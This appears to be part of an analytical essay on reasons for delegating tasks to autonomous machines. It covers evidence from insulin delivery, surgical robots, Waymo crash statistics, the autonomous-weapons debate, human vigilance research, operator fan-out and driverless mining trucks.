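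Other trials found much larger differences. In *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*, 26 adults spent 66 percent of the time in range with automatic dosing and 32 percent with standard insulin therapy. For people on dialysis, *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults* reports 53 percent against 38 percent, using a narrower range. These patients got new equipment and automatic decisions at the same time, so the trials can't separate the two effects. According to *The Artificial Pancreas and Type 1 Diabetes*, trials also differ too much in design and patients to subtract one trial's results from another's, and people with the worst control at the start improve the most.

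Manufacturers sometimes have ties to this research. *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes* discloses that employees of Medtronic, which makes insulin pumps, read the manuscript before submission. It also states that the authors changed nothing afterwards and that the funders had no role in the study.

### Surgery

Surgeons can have robotic accuracy without delegating the operation, so an autonomous surgical robot has to offer something beyond accuracy. With the da Vinci system, a surgeon controls the robot's arms from a console. Hospitals performed about 3.15 million operations this way in 2025, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026).

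Kim, Chen and colleagues, in *SRT-H* (2025), trained a robot to find, clip and cut the correct duct and artery, which is one part of a gallbladder removal. The robot succeeded on all eight test gallbladders, which were outside the body and not used in its training. Nobody intervened in the surgery itself, although people loaded the clips and changed the tools, as *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* notes. Johns Hopkins University said the robot was slower than a human surgeon but got results comparable to an expert's, according to The Robot Report.

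Eight successes in eight attempts is promising, but a robot that fails three times in ten would still succeed eight times in a row about 6 percent of the time. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the robot's planning software chose the right next step 97 percent of the time but the right correction only 70 percent of the time. An organ on a bench doesn't bleed or move with the patient's breathing, so a robot in a living patient would probably need to correct mistakes more often.

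Yee and colleagues have since tested a robot on living animals. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations on four live rabbits, and trained software on the recordings. Two robot arms then tried to remove the appendix from each of four other rabbits and succeeded in three. Several of the researchers are affiliated with Rosota, a company in Seoul.

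In this experiment, the surgeon pressed a key to select each of the operation's four phases: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut and cutting. Yee and colleagues had meant the software to recognise the current phase from the video, but this failed with the endoscope they used on the animals. The robot also needed the surgeon's permission to switch on the electric cutting current. It handled the movements well enough in three animals, but because it relied on the surgeon for these decisions, Yee and colleagues don't claim full autonomy.

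Much of the accuracy came from better measurement. The instruments' sensors had different delays, and correcting for these cut the error in measuring a moving instrument's depth from 2.7 to 1.4 millimetres. In simulation, the robot lifted the appendix in 81 percent of attempts with the correction, compared with 19 percent without it. Accurate sensors could also help a surgeon, for example by warning when an instrument goes too deep. Eight organs and four rabbits are too few to show that either robot is more exact than a surgeon working through the same kind of arms.

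### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis provide far more data. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs them in several American cities. Its public record, *Safety Impact*, covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Over that distance, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with an injury than average human drivers would have had in the same places, and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues published a peer-reviewed comparison, also the company's own work, covering 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, it shows 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections.

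The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, has checked the claim independently. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They found 1.28 crashes per million miles serious enough to report to the police, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent). The rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower.

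All of these percentages depend on the human benchmark, and the records of human and driverless crashes differ in several ways.

| Difference between the records | Which side it favours if ignored | What analysts can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies have had to report even slight contacts, while people report larger crashes | Human drivers | Leave out the driverless crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't report |
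| People fail to report many crashes, including about a third of those with injuries | Human drivers | Add an estimate of the missing crashes |
| Driverless cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people to hurt | Driverless cars, in counts of injuries | Count crashes of every severity |
| The cars drive on particular streets and, in these data, not on freeways | Either | Drop the freeways and compare the same areas |
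| The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers | Driverless cars, if the question is how well a person can drive | Estimate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers, for which mileage data are lacking |

Teoh and colleagues dealt with the first difference by reading the reports of 736 incidents and judging whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They decided that 78 percent were too minor to report to the police. Such judgements are subjective, so all three authors coded the reports and discussed the cases where they disagreed.

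Estimates of the human crash rate can differ several-fold depending on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes, and it adds an estimate for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area and don't adjust for unreported crashes. The two analyses also cover different years.

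Waymo would keep its advantage if at least one of these choices were reversed. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles across all its cities, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. Removing the adjustment for unreported crashes would lower the benchmark to about 2.56, but Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower.

Empty cars have a larger effect on claims about severity. Teoh and colleagues counted crashes involving 64 Waymo cars, 31 of which were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared driverless cars from all companies with human-driven cars. Among the more serious crashes, 28 percent of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66 percent of the human ones. The figure for driverless cars with passengers was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about two fifths of the gap.

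The data provide little evidence about the rarest and worst outcomes. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash, but at the human rate there would have been only about one in 50 million miles. They also found that Waymo's cars had slightly more crashes with cyclists per mile than human drivers did, regardless of who hit whom. That result is based on only three crashes, so the true rate could be much higher or lower than the human rate. The figures also don't apply to driverless cars in general. In 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a competitor, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and Cruise stopped driverless operations the same year.

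Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but other drivers ran into them only 40 percent less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Single-vehicle crashes were 85 percent rarer. The advantage therefore seems to come from avoiding the driver's own mistakes, many of which are caused by inattention, drink or tiredness. This is mostly a gain in consistency, since a sober and attentive person also seldom drives into the back of a stationary car.

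Drivers can get some of this gain without handing over full control. Automatic emergency braking roughly halves the rate at which they hit the vehicle in front. Waymo's 91 percent reduction was measured differently, so the gap between the two figures is only a rough measure of what full autonomy adds. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study found 92 percent fewer injury claims than for the overall driving population, and 90 percent fewer than for drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance.

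The driver assistance that carmakers now sell therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage. But the newest ordinary cars don't have Waymo's full set of sensors. To separate the effect of autonomy from that of better sensors, researchers would have to compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers whose cars had the same sensors, plus software that could warn the driver and brake.

### The humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons

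The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known argument that autonomous weapons could spare civilians, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Fear, anger or a desire for revenge sometimes leads soldiers to kill people whom the law protects. Under stress, they may also interpret what they see to match what they expect. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. A robot has none of these emotions and no life to protect, so it can wait for more information before firing. Arkin proposed software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block any that would break them. He claims only that such robots could break the law less often than soldiers do, not that they would be perfect.

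The point about self-preservation fits the rule that a shooter should be surer of a threat before firing when a mistaken shot would do more harm relative to the harm a correct one would prevent. As a hypothetical example, a soldier who gives equal weight to his own death and to killing an innocent person will shoot when he is more than 50 percent sure the target is a threat. If losing a robot is only a hundredth as bad as killing an innocent person, the robot should hold fire until it is 99 percent sure. The robot's advantage shrinks if it is protecting soldiers nearby, because holding fire then risks their lives.

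But a remotely operated robot has the same advantage, because its controller is out of danger and can also wait. A machine that decides for itself is needed only to keep anger, prejudice and fatigue out of the decision.

More recent versions of the argument emphasise human failings. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions. He cites decades of psychological research to argue that no such person exists, and thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than people do. In the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, the defence researcher T. X. Hammes likewise blames many killings on fatigue, anger or prejudice. He adds that a smart sea mine, which is designed to recognise its target, is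 probably less likely to hurt noncombatants than an old mine that explodes on contact.

Autonomy itself could make mines better at identifying ships, because nobody can sit beside a mine for months and inspect each one that passes. But the comparison is with a weapon that doesn't discriminate at all, and Hammes offers his conclusion as a fair assumption rather than a measured result.

Hitoshi Nasu and Christopher Korpela base their argument more on sensors in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate*. They expect on-board sensors to let a weapon suspend its attack if civilians appear, and they expect more accurate weapons to need less explosive. Neither benefit requires the machine to choose the target. A person could choose it and authorize the weapon only to call off the attack. This would delegate much less to the machine, and its mistakes would usually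 result in a missed target rather than a wrongful death.

### Surrender, repeated errors and more strikes

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, forbids attacks on civilians and on fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Critics doubt that a machine can recognise these people. A man with a rifle in a village may be a fighter, a guard or a farmer, and a soldier who wants to surrender may raise his hands, wave a shirt or drop his weapon. Judging such cases requires understanding what people intend, and an enemy may fake the signs.

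Heller replies that the law requires such understanding far less often than critics assume, and that where it does, people's biases make them unreliable. This reply is strong for targets that a sensor can identify by a distinctive signal. For example, the Harpy, an Israeli drone that Hammes describes, flies to a set area and searches for a class of targets by their electromagnetic emissions. The reply is much weaker for the man in the village. Evidence that soldiers often misjudge him doesn't show that a machine would judge him better. Showing that would require testing both on the same cases. Heller's claim is about what machines will eventually be able to do.

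Some critics would object to autonomous weapons no matter how precise they became. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, held that a person should decide afresh each time whether to take a life, even if a machine would be more accurate. Heller answers that a person has already decided, by setting the rules for what the machine may attack. That is true, but that person decided about a kind of target, while Heyns wanted a decision about each individual.

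Another objection is that consistency can cause many machines to make the same error at once. Suppose that 1,000 soldiers each face a difficult choice and each has a 1 percent chance of getting it wrong. If their errors are independent, about ten of them will make a mistake, and it is practically impossible that 100 will. A thousand copies of one program could have the same average error rate, but their errors could occur together. If the program misclassifies a certain kind of farm tool as a rifle, every copy that encounters one may fire. This could lead to many wrongful killings on the same day, a risk that the average error rate does not show.

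In a mild example of a shared weakness, Waymo suspended its driverless car service in Atlanta when its cars could not handle floods, according to a headline linked from Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that engineers can correct a shared fault in every copy at once, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one. Testers can also look for such faults before anyone uses the weapon, and Heller would demand "meaningful human certification" instead of human control. These are real advantages where conditions resemble the tests and somebody notices the errors quickly. A taxi company learns of a stranded car within minutes and can stop the service, but an army may not learn for weeks whom its weapons killed. Its enemy also has every reason to create conditions that the testers never tried.

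Greater accuracy may also lead commanders to attack more often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each strike kills two civilians on average, so 100 strikes kill 200. If better weapons reduce the average to 0.5 and commanders then approve 500 strikes because each seems acceptable, 250 civilians die. A claim that a weapon is more humane therefore needs a figure for total harm as well as harm per strike. The total depends partly on how carefully people review the extra targets.

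Heller discusses the same effect at the level of whole wars. If machines replace soldiers, fewer soldiers die, and democratic governments may find it easier to go to war. He considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons and thinks critics understate it, because fewer civilian deaths would also make war easier to accept. He replies that most weapons of the past century have had this effect, so the objection is really to modern warfare. That answers anyone who would ban autonomous weapons for this reason alone but keep guided bombs. It doesn't show that autonomous weapons will save civilians, because extra wars could cancel out the lives saved in each one. Teoh and colleagues see a milder form of the problem in robotaxis, whose safety benefit could shrink or even reverse if they add traffic.

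## Endurance: tasks that outlast human attention

A machine may be worth using because the job lasts longer than a person can, even if the machine is no faster or more exact. Operators who cite endurance may mean that a vehicle can stay out longer because nobody on board needs food, sleep or a way home. They may also mean that a machine can keep watching for a rare event after a person's attention would fade, or that one person can look after many machines because each needs help only occasionally.

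Keeping watch without fatigue requires delegation because the machine has to identify what is worth reporting. Looking after many machines also requires it, because each must operate on its own while the person attends to another. Long trips don't require delegation, since remote pilots can work in shifts.

### Vehicles that carry no crew

The American Reaper drone can fly for about 27 hours without refuelling. In 2025 the Zephyr, a solar-powered aircraft from the Airbus subsidiary AALTO, stayed up for 67 days. In 2019 a wind-powered sea drone from the company Saildrone circled Antarctica in 196 days.

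People can last surprisingly long too. In 1958 and 1959, two men kept a small Cessna in the air for nearly 65 days, refueling from a truck that drove beneath them. One of them fell asleep at the controls, and the autopilot kept the aircraft flying until he woke. The Zephyr flew only about two days longer, but it did so without a crew.

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) describes how long drone flights were useful in Iraq and Afghanistan. Remote operators, working in shifts, kept drones over convoy routes and often saw people planting bombs. They followed the bombers when they left, which helped the military find the rest of the network.

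Fuel, weather and breakdowns still limit a vehicle without a crew. Breakdowns may even matter more, because a ship's crew also repairs the ship.

In road freight, American law limits truck drivers to 11 hours of driving after 10 hours off duty. At an average of 60 miles an hour, a 1,000-mile trip takes nearly 17 hours of driving, so a lone driver needs about 27 hours with the rest period. A driverless truck could save those 10 hours, but so could two drivers taking turns. The endurance argument for driverless trucks therefore depends on the cost of the second driver, and it is weaker on short routes. In 2025, the company Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston, a trip of about four hours that one driver can easily make. Within weeks, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, although the software still drove.

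### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book, they were well trained and clearly motivated, but missed more and more submarines as a watch went on. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his best-known results in 1948.

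In *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes how Mackworth had people watch a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock. The pointer moved the same distance every second, except that 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 movements, it skipped a step. The observers had to report each skip. Some watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

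The vigilance decrement is the decline over time in a watcher's detection of rare signals. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch, and then declined more slowly for the rest of it. Later experiments found that the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it happens in the first 15.

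The half-hour break restored performance fully. Mackworth also had some people wait for a telephone message during the watch. Waiting made them worse overall, but when the call came after an hour and urged them to try harder, their detection rose sharply. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone, where they should expect more signals. This made no difference, so knowing the watch had become more important wasn't enough to improve their performance.

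The share of signals that people detect varies a great deal between tasks, so endurance alone doesn't make a machine the better watcher. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, redraw results from three laboratories in which signals came about 30 times an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85 to 75 percent. In the other two, it began at around 70 percent and ended slightly above 50. A machine that detected a steady 70 percent would have outperformed the observers in those two laboratories for nearly the whole watch, but never those in the first.

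A machine can watch a scene around the clock, but somebody has to look at its false alarms. If it checks once a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, it will raise between eight and nine a day.

Vigilance doesn't always decline over time. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) mention a study in which people inspecting mammograms didn't get worse at detecting signs of cancer. They also discuss the psychologist Peter Hancock's argument that the decline occurs largely because laboratory experimenters make people keep a pointless watch. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that researchers have found similar declines in automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. They add that the typical curve describes groups and often fits individuals badly, which makes it hard for an operator to set one watch length that suits everybody.

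### Missed signals, caution and lapses

An observer who misses more signals may have become worse at telling signals from everything else, which is a loss of sensitivity. The observer may instead have become less willing to report anything doubtful, which is a stricter criterion. Researchers separate these by counting false alarms as well as correct detections. Sensitivity, written d′, is

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

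where *H* is the share of signals that the observer reports, *F* is the share of non-signals reported by mistake, and *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

Suppose an observer first reports 80 percent of signals and 2 percent of non-signals, which gives a d′ of 2.9. If the figures an hour later are 60 percent and 0.4 percent, d′ is still 2.9, and the observer has only become more cautious. If the observer reports 60 percent of signals but still 2 percent of non-signals, d′ has fallen to 2.3.

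In the 1970s, most researchers attributed most of the decrement to caution. They expected sensitivity to fall only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues challenged this view. According to Klein and Feltmate, it covered 138 conditions from 42 studies, and sensitivity fell in the vast majority. The average effect size was 0.73, meaning that sensitivity dropped between the first and last parts of the watch by about three quarters of the typical random variation in scores.

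Klein and Feltmate doubt that sensitivity explains so much. Many of the experiments produced very few false alarms, which makes d′ hard to estimate. People may also stop attending for a while. Someone who is daydreaming or looking away reports no signals and raises no false alarms, which in the averages looks like a mixture of caution and lower sensitivity. Recent work supports this doubt. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite a study by McCarley and colleagues that found changes in caution, lapses and guessing, but not in sensitivity.

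How an operator should respond depends on why a watcher fails to report signals. A clearer display should help a watcher who can't make them out. It would do less for one who sees them but hesitates to report them, and almost nothing for one who has stopped looking.

### Boredom or overload

Some psychologists think that continuous watching is hard work because it uses up people's limited mental resources faster than they can recover. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which performance declined more on more demanding tasks, and lack of sleep made the decline worse.

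Others think that observers have too little to do, and that the monotony bores them and lets their thoughts drift. In support of this view, researchers have found that observers report more off-task thoughts as the watch continues, and that more varied or engaging tasks improve detection.

Both could be right if performance is best at a moderate level of demand. Hemmerich and colleagues describe an experiment that found a clear decline in performance under low and high mental load and none under moderate load, but other researchers haven't always been able to repeat the result.

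Mackworth's telephone call is evidence against the simplest version of the overload theory. If an hour of watching had exhausted something that only rest could restore, a short message shouldn't have improved detection so sharply. Lupiáñez and colleagues describe newer experiments in which greater motivation and interest also reduced the decline. They think no single theory explains the decline.

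Giving a bored watcher more to do is a risky remedy. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours. Their performance declined little or not at all, but they missed many signals throughout. In another experiment, by Jerison, people watched three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal onward.

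### Filling a seat around the clock

People usually keep a continuous watch by working in shifts. A week has 168 hours, so a post that must always be staffed needs 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people working 40 hours each, assuming nobody is ever away. If each person loses 50 working days a year to leave, public holidays, sickness and training, their working year falls from 2,080 hours to 1,680, and covering all 8,760 hours in a year takes 8,760 ÷ 1,680, or about 5.2 people.

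Keeping watchers alert can double the staff needed for each seat, from 5.2 people to 10.4. Mackworth's best schedule alternates half an hour on watch with half an hour off, so an operator who follows it must have two people on duty for each seat. The operator recovers some of the extra labor if the person on a break from watching can do other useful work.

If a person can look after several machines, the cost of each falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

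| Arrangement | People for each machine, around the clock |
| --- | --- |
| Two people for each machine | 10.4 |
| One person for each machine | 5.2 |
| One person for three machines | 1.7 |
| One person for six machines | 0.9 |

Going from two people on duty per machine to one for every three machines saves 8.7 staff per machine, while assigning each person six machines instead of three saves less than one more per machine.

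### How many machines one person can run

The fan-out depends on how long each machine can manage alone. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. Then

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

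If a machine can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, it takes up 2 of every 12 minutes of an operator's time, so one operator can run six machines.

A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that drives in a given direction until it meets an obstacle. Slowing it down lengthens the time before it gets stuck, which raises the fan-out, but the robot also takes longer to arrive. A more autonomous robot may need much longer instructions, which can cancel the gain. Interaction time also tends to rise with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each was doing. Someone who doesn't trust a robot will check on it long before it needs help.

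The figure of six also assumes that the machines need help in perfect rotation, with the person busy every minute. In practice, requests overlap. If neglect and interaction times vary randomly (exponentially, in the usual queueing model) around averages of 10 and 2 minutes, a machine in a group of six waits an average of about 2.8 minutes for help. On average, about four machines are working at a time, compared with five under perfect rotation. The person is still idle for about a fifth of the time because the requests come in bunches.

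Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With a wait of 2.8 minutes, the result is about three machines instead of six. The paper also cites studies in which people did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the queueing example, the person is busy 81 percent of the time with six machines and 60 percent with four.

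The wait for help is longer when the machines share a problem. If one storm stops all six at once, the last waits 10 minutes, assuming nothing else happens in the meantime.

Earlier simulations had found that one person could control from 1 to 12 drones, depending largely on how much the drones did for themselves. Cummings and Mitchell built a simulation in which each person supervised four highly automated drones attacking air defences. The drones started with planned routes and targets. The person watched their progress, changed the plans when something unexpected happened, and sometimes armed and fired the weapons.

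When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting times, the predicted number of drones one person could handle fell by up to 67 percent, which would reduce six drones to two. The main cause was loss of situation awareness, meaning the person hadn't noticed that a drone needed help. Even under management by exception, a highly automated arrangement in which the person steps in only when something goes wrong, the prediction fell by 36 percent. These figures are upper limits from a model of one simulated mission, and a different task would give different ones. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) have since proposed a model that they report is more accurate than those based on neglect time.

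Commercial operators leave a margin too. In 2023, Cruise said remote assistants were helping its driverless taxis 2 to 4 percent of the time. Under the simple formula, one assistant could serve 25 to 50 cars, but Cruise said it had one for every 15 to 20.

### The crews behind uncrewed systems

Unmanned aircraft haven't saved the US Air Force many people. The Defense Science Board reported in 2012 that the Air Force had declared unmanned platforms its most critical staffing problem. In 2011, the Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, and 300 for the larger Global Hawk.

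Pilots are a small part of this number. By the staffing calculation above, filling a pilot's seat and a sensor operator's seat takes about 10 people. The true figure may be twice as high, because crews also brief, train and handle take-offs and landings. Even then, an aircraft that flew itself would still need almost nine-tenths of the 168 people.

About a third of the staff who supported the Air Force's drones worked on turning sensor data into useful information, and the Defense Science Board found that they could hardly keep up. If that share applied to the Predator, it would be 56 people, enough to staff about 11 positions around the clock. The aircraft's endurance created much of this work, since a camera that runs for 24 hours produces 24 hours of video. A crewed aircraft watching for as long with the same camera would need the same analysts, so an operator who wants to reduce staff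 would do better to automate some of the analysis than the flying.

The Board gives other reasons for the large crews. The military had rushed prototypes to war and used them in ways their designers hadn't planned. When the automation couldn't cope with a new use, commanders added people to work around it. The designers had also given little thought to which decisions a computer could take over.

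The Board expected autonomy to reduce the number of people needed, for example by letting one person manage several aircraft that take off, navigate and land by themselves. But it warned, like Dekker and Woods, that machines also change the work of the people who remain. Two years later, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2014) still listed lower staffing as a requirement for future systems.

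These are old figures for remotely operated aircraft, and newer systems may do better. But civilian operators can also have large crews. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers for each of its driverless cars. An ordinary taxi that runs day and night needs about five drivers, plus a share of the firm's mechanics and dispatchers, so Cruise may still have used fewer people per car.

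### Watching a machine that rarely fails

An operator who delegates a long task usually still wants somebody to watch the machine, which gives that person a vigilance task of their own. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* points out that such tasks are becoming more common because technology takes over the moment-to-moment work and leaves people to supervise.

Supervising a machine is often harder than keeping the watch it took over. Mackworth's observers had 36 signals an hour to find. If a machine fails once in 1,000 hours, its supervisor will see fewer than two failures in a year's 1,680 working hours. People detect rarer signals less reliably, so a more reliable machine is harder to supervise. According to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, drivers whose vigilance has declined while a car drives itself are also likely to stop monitoring and turn to something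 unrelated to driving.

A more reliable machine can still be worth having even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of its failures. In an invented example, an old machine fails 10 times in 10,000 hours and its supervisor catches nine of the failures, so one gets through. A new machine fails once in 10,000 hours, but its supervisor, who has almost never seen a failure, has only an even chance of catching it. On average, half a failure gets through, so a machine that is ten times as reliable makes the operation only twice as safe. An operator who assumed that the supervisor would still catch nine in ten would expect a tenfold improvement.

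Supervision also becomes very expensive for each failure it catches. Keeping one person at the new machine around the clock takes about 5.2 people, who would catch about one failure every two years. That may be worth the expense at a nuclear plant but not at a warehouse.

Experiments suggest that breaks restore people's ability to detect signals, and that telling people how well they are doing can reduce the decline in detection over time. People who have trained with frequent signals also do better later when signals are rare. An operator could therefore train supervisors on many simulated failures and mix some into the real watch, provided that nobody mistakes a real failure for a test.

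Another remedy is to have the machine call for help, so that nobody has to watch it continuously. This works well when the machine can detect that it is stuck, but not when its model of the situation is wrong, because nothing then triggers the call. A separate monitoring program can catch some of these failures without tiring, but it will miss any that come from a mistake it shares with the machine.

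The same difficulty applies to AI agents, which now work alone for hours at a stretch. People who must approve a long series of an agent's requests can also tire of doing so. An operator who delegates for endurance should therefore count on the supervisor to catch only failures that trigger an alarm or that a rested person would notice on an occasional check. For all other failures, the operator has to rely on the machine and its operating limits.

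## Removing people from danger

Sparing people from injury or death is probably the most widely accepted reason for handing work to machines. Unlike speed, precision and endurance, this reason can apply even when the machine does the job no better than a person. A robot that takes twice as long as an expert to make a bomb safe may still be the right choice because it keeps the expert away from the bomb.

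A machine that takes over a dangerous job sometimes only moves the danger to somebody else, such as the mechanic who repairs it or a civilian near its target, although operators usually describe this as removing danger. Delegation can also make dangerous operations more frequent, because an operator who risks only equipment has less reason to avoid them. Assessing a particular case requires counting the harm to everyone affected, including people who never did the job the machine took over.

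### Bombs and radiation

In 1972 the British Army began using a small remote-controlled vehicle called Wheelbarrow against car bombs in Northern Ireland. Later versions carried a camera and a device that breaks up a bomb with a jet of water. If the bomb explodes, the army loses a robot instead of a technician. When the robot can't reach a bomb, a technician in a protective suit has to approach it. Wheelbarrow is operated remotely, so the army hasn't delegated any decisions to it.

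Work in radioactive areas shows why the total danger matters as well as the danger to each person. A common limit for nuclear workers is an average dose of 20 millisieverts a year. Suppose an inspection takes 100 hours in a room where a person receives 10 millisieverts an hour. Each worker reaches the limit after two hours, so the employer needs 50 workers, who together receive 1,000 millisieverts. The employer has obeyed the limit by spreading the dose among more people. If a robot does the inspection and people enter for only five hours to install and repair it, the total falls to 50 millisieverts. A robot that keeps breaking down would lose much of this benefit, because people would have to spend more time in the room repairing it.

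*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) gives nuclear sites as an example of where autonomy can reduce the need for people to enter unsafe areas. It also describes a project to inspect underground mines with a drone. Satellite navigation doesn't work there and the drone may lose its signal, so it must be able to retrace its path and land by itself. That requirement is a reason for autonomy, whereas the danger to people alone would only justify remote control. The drone could also hit the mine's equipment and, in the worst case, cause a fire or an explosion.

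### Driverless mine trucks

The trucks that carry rock out of open-pit mines can weigh several hundred tonnes when loaded. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,070 of them worked without drivers in 2022, 706 of these in Australia. Removing the driver protects people even when an accident can't be prevented. Lightning once struck a driverless truck and made a tyre explode, which damaged the cab but hurt nobody.

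Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, used records of 998 safety incidents to compare trucks with drivers and driverless trucks at a mine in Western Australia. Between the financial years 2014 and 2018, trucks with drivers averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks averaged 866, or 11 percent fewer. The most frequent hazard for trucks with drivers was the drivers' poor awareness of their surroundings. For driverless trucks, it was the condition of the road, including objects on it.

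Not every incident injures someone, and at a rate of about one per thousand hours, most of these must have been minor. The 11 percent figure probably understates how much safer the drivers became, because a driverless truck can slide off the road without hurting a driver. The figure also doesn't show whether other people at the mine became safer.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the same paper for a much larger fall in the mine's incident rate, of more than 90 percent over the four years in which it introduced driverless trucks. The two figures must measure different things. The fall over time includes the effect of everything else that changed at the mine, so the comparison between trucks is better evidence of the effect of removing the driver. Even so, the two kinds of truck may have worked on different roads. The mining company Rio Tinto has reported about a tenfold difference in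 near-collisions between its driverless and manual sites, but that is the company's own figure.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also examined 53 summaries of incidents with driverless trucks that the state regulator published between 2010 and 2021. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a driver entered the path assigned to a driverless truck, and seven of these ended in a collision. Ten other incidents involved trucks losing their grip on wet roads. The summaries don't include the hours driven, so they can't be used to calculate an accident rate, but they do show that people driving near driverless trucks are still in danger.

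WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes one of the collisions. During a night shift, the control room directed a driverless truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator. The junction existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart didn't know the truck's route, and the two vehicles collided. The mine had removed the truck's driver from danger, but the water cart's driver was still exposed and now had to predict the movements of a driverless truck.

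Some of the danger comes from jobs that exist only because the trucks are driverless. In 2021, a trailer that provided a mine's wireless network failed, and two driverless trucks stopped, as designed. The mine sent two workers to drive them away. According to WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), both trucks unexpectedly drove forward as the workers tried to climb aboard.

People may also take more risks around a machine they trust. In another case, the driver of a light vehicle failed to give way to a driverless truck at a junction and passed less than 10 metres from it. The truck braked in time. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver had counted on the truck braking, and warn that the same behaviour on a slippery road could kill someone.

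Driverless trucks in open-pit mines could prevent only a small share of Western Australia's mining injuries. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Safety Performance in the Western Australian mineral industry* (2025) records one death and 591 injuries that led to lost working time in 2023–24. Only 16 percent of injuries happened in open-pit production and development, compared with 26 percent in treatment plants, so about five in six would remain even if driverless trucks prevented every injury in the pits. Truck accidents can be unusually deadly, but with only one death in the whole industry that year, it could take a long time to show that driverless trucks save lives. Accident figures also leave out slower harm from the vibration, and often dust, that people are exposed to when they drive heavy mining equipment. Driverless trucks remove that exposure.

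### Robots in factories and warehouses

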